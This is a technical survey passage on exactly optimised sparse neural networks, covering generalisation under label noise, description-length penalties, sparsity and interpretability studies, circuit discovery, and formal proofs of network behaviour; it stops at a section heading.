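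expected error ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(q)), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

plus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. For 10% wrong labels, the limit is about 28%, compared with 18% for purely random errors.

For weights with Q possible values instead of just 0 and 1, Harel and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the error of roughly 1 − Q^(−H(q)), which rises with Q. With 256 values, the limit exceeds 50% once more than about 1.7% of labels are wrong. The actual error may be much lower, but the argument no longer proves that the network does better than guessing.

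Finding the smallest network may also be unnecessary. Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for a network drawn at random from all those of a given shape that fit the data. The shape can have far more weights than there are training examples, as long as it has far fewer neurons than examples. In the proof, each neuron has a switch that can turn it off, so a large network can leave unneeded neurons inactive whatever their weights. Each small solution therefore has a huge number of copies among the larger networks, which gives a random draw a high enough chance of finding one. The error term grows with the number of neurons, so the theorem, like that of Alexander and colleagues, gives no guarantee for networks that are extremely wide for their amount of data.

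For data without wrong labels, *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* proves a similar result, that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise well if a narrow network could have produced the labels. In these settings, a solver could take hours to prove that a network is the smallest possible, and that network could have about the same error on new data as a randomly drawn one that fits. Random drawing is impractical, though, because it could take an astronomical number of draws to find a fit.

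### Measuring simplicity in bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL) scores a network by adding the number of bits needed to write it down to the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. The second number is small if the network predicts the data well. Under MDL, the best network is the one with the smallest total. Counting bits measures a network's simplicity better than counting its weights or adding up their sizes, because a single weight with enough decimal places can store a whole data set.

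*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares this objective with the usual penalties on a task with a known correct answer. The network reads strings of a's followed by equally many b's and predicts each next symbol, so it has to count the a's to know when the b's should end. Lan and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a small memory, and set its weights by hand so that it counts correctly for strings of any length.

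They also trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The longest training string had 21 a's. The best trained network handled strings with up to 72 a's. From 73 a's on, it accepted strings with one b too few.

The hand-built network uses many weights of 127 or more, since large weights keep its count exact. An L1 penalty (on the absolute weights) or an L2 penalty (on their squares) therefore penalises it heavily. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest objective value that Lan and colleagues found near the hand-built network was 250, compared with 17 near the best trained one. With description length instead, the value was lower near the hand-built network, at about 3,900 compared with 5,900 near the trained one.

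The encoding writes each weight as a fraction and uses more bits for larger numerators and denominators. The weight 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes about 57. An L1 penalty, by contrast, is more than 5,000 times as large for 127 as for 0.02234.

The hand-built network is not a global optimum under an L1 or L2 penalty, however weak the penalty is. A network trained without penalties or early stopping had a slightly lower training loss and much smaller weights, so its objective value is better at every strength of either penalty. An exact solver minimising either objective would therefore reject the hand-built network. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that another correct network, with smaller weights, might still be optimal.

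The evidence in favour of description length is weaker. Lan and colleagues compared the hand-built network only with the trained networks and with nearby ones, which they reached by changing the weights in two random directions. A network farther away could still have a shorter description and make wrong predictions.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the test to six artificial languages. They started from correct networks and searched for lower values of each objective with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better results. The table shows how far the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible value.

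| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

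The slightly negative value is possible because the test strings are a finite sample of the language. All six L2 scores and one of the description-length scores were originally infinite because the networks assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with tiny probabilities.

Without penalties, the networks grew and fitted the training strings too closely, even though the search limited their size. L1 and L2 did not reliably prevent this. For matched parentheses, the network chosen with L2 needed 1,140 bits, ten times as many as the correct one. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, the methods differed much less. For the first three languages, every method came within 1.3% of the lowest possible loss, and for strings of a's and b's, L2 did as well as description length. Much of the advantage in the table therefore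 seems to come from keeping the architecture small.

A genetic algorithm gives no lower bound, so nobody has shown that these networks have the shortest possible descriptions. Gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly, because the number of bits changes in discrete steps. Exact solvers do not need gradients, so they are well suited to this kind of objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues already come close to minimising description length. Their weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so no extra information can be stored in decimal places, and a network with fewer nonzero weights generally has a shorter description.

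Even minimising description length would not clearly lead a solver to ignore wrong labels. In Harel and colleagues' setting, memorising them takes about H(q) one-bit weights per training example, where H(q) is the binary entropy of the fraction q of labels that are wrong. A network that follows the true rule avoids those weights, but the description must then list its mistakes, which also takes about H(q) bits per example. With 1,000 examples and 10% wrong labels, each approach takes about 470 bits. Which description is shorter therefore depends on smaller terms, such as the bits needed to connect the memorised exceptions to the rest of the network.

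### Exact search in trees and regression

Decision trees and linear regression make it easier to compare exact and heuristic fitting, because researchers can work out the best model when they know how the data were generated. A decision tree tests one input at a time and makes its prediction after the last test. The usual greedy heuristic starts with the test that best separates the classes on its own, then repeats this within each resulting group.

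Suppose each example has 100 inputs that are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct class is the XOR of the first two. Neither of these inputs alone helps predict the class, so a greedy method has only about a 2% chance of starting with one of them, however much training data it has. If it starts with any other input, a tree with two levels of questions is wrong on half of all new examples.

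An exact method searches all 15.7 million trees of this size. With 20 training examples, about 20 wrong trees should fit perfectly by luck, alongside two versions of the right one, so a certified optimum will often be a wrong tree. With 40 examples, the same search and certificate almost always lead to the right tree, because the chance that any wrong tree fits perfectly is below 2%.

Greedy selection can fail in regression for a similar reason. Suppose the target is half the difference between two inputs that share a large disturbance, and a third input is a noisy copy of the target. If the disturbance has nine times the target's variance and the noise has the same variance as the target, a greedy method picks the noisy copy first. After it adds a second input, 47% of the target's variance is still unexplained. An exact search for the best two inputs picks the pair that share the disturbance,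 which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and predicts new cases perfectly.

Exact selection has no such advantage when the data are mostly noise. Suppose none of 100 uncorrelated inputs has anything to do with the answer. Exact and greedy selection of a single input then both choose the one with the strongest accidental relation to the answer. That input adds between seven and eight times as much error to new predictions as one picked in advance would. Halving its weight increases the training error but cuts the added error to a quarter. If the relation were real and strong, halving the weight would throw away useful information. The certified regression models of Liu and colleagues select the inputs exactly and also shrink the weights by penalising their squares.

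## Whether sparsity makes a network easier to understand

Supporters of sparse networks expect people to understand these networks better, whatever their accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change a property of a model, such as its number of inputs, and measure what people can then do with it.

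Someone who understands a network should be able to work out its output by hand, name what its parts do, notice when it is wrong, and foresee the effect of a change. All of this is easy for the fertiliser network max(0, x − 1). The bias of −1 means that the first unit of fertiliser has no effect, and doubling the weight would make the predicted yield start rising at half a unit and rise twice as steeply. In larger networks, a person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone with a calculator can compute the output of a network with thirty neurons without knowing what any of them does.

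### From few weights to understanding

The argument for sparsity is that fewer nonzero weights leave less to read. If the remaining parts have meanings people can name and combine in a simple way, a reader can follow how the network gets from input to output, and should then be able to catch its mistakes and say which inputs matter. Ataei and colleagues go straight from sparsity to interpretability when they write that minimising their weight penalty yields "sparse and interpretable parameterizations". Sparsity itself guarantees only the smaller number of nonzero weights, and even that may not help much. If three quarters of the 12,704 weights in the small digit classifier were zero, 3,176 would still be left to read.

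The ovarian cancer data, with 4,000 measurements per patient, look like a good case for sparsity because the solver's sparse network matched the 95% test accuracy of a dense network trained by gradient descent. In plots of one neuron from each network, the dense network's weights are spread over the whole range of measurements, while the sparse network's weights are 1 on a few measurements and 0 on the rest.

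The sparse neuron is easier to compute by hand, because a doctor only has to add up a few numbers and compare the total with a threshold, whereas the dense neuron needs thousands of multiplications. But the claim that the sparse network is interpretable is based on looking at the two plots. The experiment did not test whether doctors could spot the network's errors or predict its answers, and the plot shows which measurements the neuron uses but not how they relate to cancer.

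### What people do with a simple model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran such tests with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a model with no hidden layer. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions predicted the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

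In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. Following it more closely would have helped them on typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

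The likely reason is too much information. People who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own estimates for typical apartments were the least accurate. In a third experiment, people priced every apartment before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

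These results suggest that sparsity helps people work out a model's output, since two visible weights were easier to use than eight. They give no reason to expect that sparsity helps people catch more errors. A short warning about an unusual input helped more with catching errors than the complete formula did. The participants were laypeople, though, and specialists might make better use of the weights.

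*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) applies sparsity only to the final layer of a deep network. It concludes that this makes networks easier to debug, and describes experiments in which people predicted a model's output, looked for spurious correlations and checked misclassifications. Fitting this layer is a convex problem because the layer is linear and the method penalises both the absolute and the squared weights. A solver can therefore find the best final layer for the given features without searching over which weights to keep. But those features come from the deep network underneath, so a reader still has to find out what each one responds to.

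### Does pruning make the parts easier to name?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, studied whether pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, makes the network easier to understand. They examined 2,048 units of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Each unit applies one filter across the image. For each unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with regions labelled as a colour, texture, object or scene. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area.

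This is a lenient standard. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and a dog covers 100 pixels, an overlap of ten pixels is enough for the unit to count as a dog detector.

Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of a network's remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained it. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell along with the network's accuracy. It should have risen if surplus weights had been obscuring a simpler function. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. The method removes weights but keeps every unit, so the result may not apply to networks with fewer neurons.

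A decision could become simpler as a whole even if single units do not. Researchers study this by looking for circuits, small sets of a network's parts that reproduce its behaviour on one task while all other parts are held at a fixed value. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) searched for circuits in a vision transformer, a type of image network, before and after pruning 70% or 90% of its weights. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang found sets of nodes that reproduced the network's decision about whether an image showed that object, and compared sets that did so equally well.

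In the original network, a circuit contained on average 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the pruned networks, the circuits were between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points larger. The number of weights is a misleading measure of simplification here. The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but pruning had removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits held at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had in the original network.

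### Language models trained to be sparse

Keeping a network sparse during training has had better results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer and fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also forced about three quarters of the activations to zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits of a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with a similar overall loss.

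Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another records whether it opened with a single or a double mark. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, carries this record to the end of the string.

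Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that unmatched brackets in a comment would make it close too many. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence that we understand the circuit than its small size is, because the predictions could have been wrong.

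Gao and colleagues did not rely on global optimality for this success. They used AdamW, a form of gradient descent, and their procedure gives no lower bound on the loss. They estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models.

A circuit can also be small and readable but misrepresent the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in two tasks, but in a third task only some of them did, and by a smaller margin. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit was larger than the one for the ordinary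 task of choosing "he" or "she", which had about ten nodes, but the search should not have found any small circuit for the nonsense task.

Another of Drori's tasks shows how such a circuit can mislead. In sentences where one person urges another to do something, the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the person named first. Every sentence used in the search named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. In those cases the full model was right 81% of the time, while many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

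Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion against sparse training. Drori also replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Drori found that zeros usually gave smaller circuits but suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones.

Even if a circuit reproduces a prediction well, other parts of the network may also support that prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts. Fourteen of the circuits gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. But for five of the prompts, the word kept more than a fifth of its original probability after the circuit was removed from the full network, so other neurons also supported it. Someone who knew only the circuit would have overestimated the effect of removing it.

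In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across ordinary text instead of whole circuits on one task. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where this changed the model's predictions most, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

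| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity helped. One weight in the code model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher than this suggests, because the rules could describe little more than the nearby words. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

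It isn't clear why these language models became easier to understand when the pruned image networks did not. The language models had between 98% and 99.9% of their weights at zero and were sparse during training. Zhang removed at most 90% of the weights, after training. Frankle and Bau retrained nearly from the start, but they also stopped at lower levels of sparsity and measured something different. Ataei and colleagues' networks had between 30% and 81% zeros in their layers, which is closer to the pruned networks, but they are so much smaller that neither group of experiments is a reliable guide to their readability.

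### Different inputs, almost the same objective

Even if a reader completely understands one sparse network, others may fit the data almost as well and work differently. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all models whose objective values are within a small tolerance of the best. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The fertiliser problem shows how this happens when two inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose the extra yield now rises linearly with fertiliser and water has no effect. The farm gives more water to plots that get more fertiliser, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99. Differences in soil add random variation to the yield. This variation and the effect of fertiliser each have a variance of 1. The solver can use only one input.

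The best model with fertiliser has an expected squared error of 1, all of it from the soil. The best model with water has an expected error of 1 + (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.02. With only 100 plots, chance often reverses this difference. The input with the higher correlation with yield in the sample fits better. On a suitable scale, fertiliser's lead averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the variation is normally distributed, the lead is negative in about 24% of samples. An exact solver then chooses water and correctly certifies that choice as optimal. With 1,000 plots, this would happen in about 1% of samples.

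A test set would barely show the problem, because the water model's error on new plots is only 2% higher. But if the farm starts to water more without adding fertiliser, the model will predict an increase in the harvest that doesn't happen. Someone who reads the formula can work out exactly how the prediction will change and still be wrong about the harvest.

Sparsity makes this harder to notice. A penalty on the squared weights would tend to divide the weight between the two inputs, showing that both go with higher yields. A limit of one input leaves the other out of the formula. Even when the solver picks fertiliser, the formula does not show that fertiliser is the cause, because the objective only measures how well an input predicts the yield.

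The ovarian cancer data allow many more such substitutions. Even if none of the 4,000 measurements were related to cancer, about ten would have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the diagnosis among 100 patients by chance. Measurements that are related to cancer can have substitutes too. If a network used ten measurements and each had one close substitute, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations with almost the same objective value. So although the few measurements in the solver's plot are enough to make good predictions, they need not be causes of the disease, and other measurements may also be useful predictors.

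### What an exact solver can add

An exact solver can list the alternatives. Let rᵢ be a binary variable that is 1 if the network uses input i, and suppose the best network with at most k inputs uses all k inputs in the set S. Adding the constraint

Σ rᵢ ≤ k − 1, summed over the inputs in S,

forbids that combination, and solving again gives the best network with a different one. Repeating this until the objective value exceeds the chosen tolerance produces every combination of k inputs within the tolerance, provided that the solver closes the gap each time. (Smaller combinations need separate runs with a lower k.) In the farm example, the list would contain fertiliser and water, with nearly equal errors. The farm would then know that it has to vary the two separately to find out which one matters.

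If the list is too long to read, the solver can test one input at a time. It sets all weights on that input to zero and solves again. If the new lower bound is above the tolerance, every near-optimal network in the class uses the input. Gradient descent can only show that an input is unnecessary, by finding a network within the tolerance that doesn't use it.

For sparse linear models, such checks are already feasible. Liu and colleagues' largest drug-discovery model has 25 inputs. If each rerun with one input left out took as long as certifying the original model, all 25 would take about four and a half hours. For networks with hidden layers, each rerun can be as hard as the original problem, which solvers often cannot finish. Ataei and colleagues' runs, for example, stopped before ruling out better networks with different inputs.

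A solver can also prove that no sparser network fits as well. It lowers the limit on nonzero weights by one and shows that every network within the new limit has a higher training error. The remaining weights are then known to be necessary for this fit in this class of networks. But the sparsest network may not be the most readable one, or the right one. In the earlier example with three inputs, the solver would certify the network that relies on the coincidental third input, although the one with two weights computes the real rule.

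## What a complete mathematical description of a network reveals

Ataei and colleagues describe their formulation of neural networks as both exact and interpretable. These are separate properties, because an exact description of a network can still be hard to understand. The word "exact" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a network's weights, to constraints that reproduce its computation, or to a statement of what it is supposed to do.

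A computer stores an exact value for each weight in a trained network. Any trained ReLU network whose inputs have known limits can also be encoded exactly, using four linear inequalities and one binary variable for each neuron. A network with three layers of ten neurons therefore needs 30 binary variables. The encoding works just as well for a network trained by gradient descent as for one trained by an exact solver.

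People have to supply the specification, a statement of the intended behaviour. The weights of the fertiliser network determine that it predicts 2 at 3 units, but someone has to state that the extra yield should stop rising at 1 before we can call this prediction wrong. The training objective covers only the plots the farm has measured.

### Absolute values and parity

Some formulas make it easy to see what a network does. For example, in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the first neuron passes on positive numbers and the second makes negative numbers positive, so the network computes the absolute value |x|. The network 0.001 ReLU(1000x) + 50 ReLU(−0.02x) computes the same function, but few readers would see this immediately. A penalty on the absolute or squared weights favours the first version, whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. Without a penalty, both versions have the same training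 error and the same certificate.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same pattern to write XOR as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With more inputs, XOR becomes parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If s is the number of ones among ten inputs, a network with ten hidden neurons can compute parity as

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 9).

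Its graph zigzags between 0 at even values of s and 1 at odd ones. Anyone who knows this rule can predict every output by counting. However, no smaller part of an input explains its output, because hiding any one of the ten values means the output could be either 0 or 1. Saliency, the German project's measure of explainability, doesn't help either, since changing any single input always changes the output and all ten are equally important.

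### How hard it is to find a short reason

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output, whatever the other values are. It is minimal if the set would no longer fix the output after dropping any value, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer values. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if x₁ is 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. For the input 1, 1, 1, the value of x₁ alone is a minimum sufficient reason. The values of x₂ and x₃ together are minimal but not minimum, because x₁ alone is a smaller reason. If a network computes parity, the only sufficient reason is the whole input.

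In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's output, when all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. This is easy for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 4, and the input is 1, 1, 0, 1. Compared with their opposites, these values raise the sum by 5, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Even the first value, which has the largest effect, is not enough by itself, because the other three could bring the sum down to 3. With the first two values fixed, the sum cannot fall below 6, so they are a minimum sufficient reason.

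The table shows the results for this question and three related ones. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values fix the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer values fix the output? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k or fewer values change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
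| With some values fixed, how many inputs give the output 1? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a counterexample that is quick to check. Here the counterexample is a choice of the remaining values that changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than both NP and coNP. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would still be as hard as an NP problem even with a machine that answered every NP question instantly. Finding a short reason for a network's output is this hard because there are many sets of values to try and each one is hard to check. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

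Networks are harder to analyze than the other models because they can implement any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. Someone could therefore build a network that outputs 1 only for solutions to a difficult puzzle. Even if you knew every weight, there would be no known fast way to find out whether the network ever outputs 1.

These results describe the worst case as models grow, and they hold however the network was trained. A computer can run the parity network on all 1,024 possible inputs in an instant. Sparsity can make larger networks just as easy to check. If a network for black-and-white images of 784 pixels has nonzero weights on only ten of them, those ten values are always a sufficient reason, and running the network on their 1,024 combinations gives the whole function. This works only if the weights are concentrated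 on a few inputs, because spreading the same number of weights over hundreds of pixels leaves far too many combinations to try.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people understand, which would have to be tested with human studies. Parity illustrates the difference, since its rule is simple but its sufficient reasons must include every input. The measure also doesn't clearly rank linear models against trees, because queries about short reasons are easier to answer for linear models, while queries about counts are easier for trees.

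### Finding the neurons that matter

A reader may want to know which neurons, rather than which inputs, produce an output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero. Finding one with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

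For a single input, a binary search easily gives a much weaker result. It puts the neurons in any order, removes the first half and checks whether the output stays the same. If it does, the search removes more, and otherwise it puts some back, halving the range each time. With 31 neurons, five checks are enough to find a circuit that works but fails when one particular neuron is removed. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal. It may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

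Removing neurons one at a time can fail too. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1, with one hidden unit for each term. The first two terms cancel, so removing both of their units leaves the output unchanged. But removing any single unit changes the output, so all three seem necessary when tested one at a time.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that common automated methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. They also suggest using solvers for the single-input problem, because NP-complete problems translate into a form that existing solvers handle fairly well. The problem for all inputs probably has no such translation of manageable size.

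### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

The best case for exactness combines all three senses of the word: known weights, a precise specification and an understanding of how the network works. That understanding can shorten a proof that the network meets the specification. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head, no ReLU layer and about 8,300 weights.

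The specification is simple, and there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all of them, with every sequence equally likely. Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows very quickly with sequence length. They therefore studied the weights and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

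One shorter proof uses sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is right on every such sequence they can form from a given sequence, it is also right on the given sequence. Even shorter proofs group many small numbers together and assume the worst case for each part of the model separately.

| Proof | Calculations, approximately | Average proven accuracy |
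|---|---|---|
| Run all sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points, although the models are just as accurate as before.

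The loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a model contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always zero. But taking the worst case of each part separately means using y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, which proves only that the total is at least −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for the worst case, which restores the bound of zero. This kind of trick accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

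Such a proof also tests the explanation it is based on. The bound is valid for any weights, so a wrong explanation can make it weak but not false. Among proofs that approximate the attention pattern by a single ranking of the numbers, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to such a ranking. This test is stricter than reading a plot of the weights, because everything the explanation leaves out weakens the bound.

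To measure accuracy alone, testing the model would be much easier than the proof. If a model makes one mistake on 1,000 random sequences, its error rate is at most about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. But the proof is certain, and it also tests the explanation. It doesn't require the network to be globally optimal or sparse.

It is unclear whether the method can work for much larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

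*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The layer is part of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width comes from the neuron's weights and whose height comes from the curve. The researchers split ReLU(x) into x/2, which is linear and easy to handle separately, and |x|/2. For |x|/2, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers at once.

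The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every pair. Yip and colleagues call a bound informative if it puts the relative error below 100%, which is a lenient standard. The bound covers only how well the integral describes this layer, so it does not by itself prove that the model adds correctly.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit behaves almost like the full network on every input in a small region. They connect the network and the circuit to a shared input and use a verification program to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region. They remove one neuron or filter at a time and keep each removal only if the proof succeeds.

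Each region consisted of three test images and all images that differ from one of them by at most a small amount at every pixel. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also built circuits by checking only the three images, then tried to prove that these circuits worked throughout the region.

| Network | Parts in full network | Parts kept by checking images | Share that worked in whole region | Parts kept with proof | Time with proof |
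|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit built with proofs worked throughout its region, by design. These circuits were only slightly larger than those built without proofs, so leaving out a few parts was often enough to make a circuit unreliable. The digit network has 10,479 weights and biases, far fewer than even a small language model.

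For the digits, the proof covers changes of up to 0.01 in each pixel value. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, nearly the whole network. In the main experiments on the three image-classification tasks, the proof limits only how much the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's. The circuit could still classify the image differently by giving another class the highest score.

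These proofs identify a set of neurons but do not explain what the neurons do. Each neuron in the first layer of the digit network still has 784 incoming weights. Gross and colleagues had to describe the mechanism to get their shorter proofs, but a verification program can check a circuit that nobody understands.

Hadad and colleagues can sometimes also prove that no smaller circuit would work. They use a stricter criterion, under which adding neurons to a working circuit can never break it, and look for small groups of neurons whose removal from the full network makes it fail that criterion. Every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each of these groups. If three groups do not overlap, for example, a working circuit needs at least three neurons. A solver finds the smallest set of neurons that includes a member of every group, and no working circuit can be smaller than that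 set.

In tests on 50 single digit images, with groups of up to three neurons, some of the circuits matched this bound and were therefore provably the smallest possible. Global optimality improves the explanation here, but it is a property of the circuit, and the network could have been trained by any method.

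## Properties proved for every input in a region

Hadad and colleagues found that circuits that work on three images often fail elsewhere in the small region around those images. Similarly, a globally optimal network's predictions can have a property on every training example but lack it on nearby inputs.

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the correct answers are also 0, 1 and 2, and the prediction should never fall as the input rises. One network that fits these examples has four hidden neurons:

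f(x) = ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1.25) + 8 ReLU(x − 1.5) − 4 ReLU(x − 1.75)

The network predicts all three training outputs exactly, so its training error is zero, the lowest possible. Its predictions also increase from each training input to the next. But between x = 1.25 and x = 1.5 the output drops from 1.25 to 0.5, and it doesn't return to f(x) = x until x = 1.75. For all other x ≥ 0, f(x) = x.

### Constraints at the training examples

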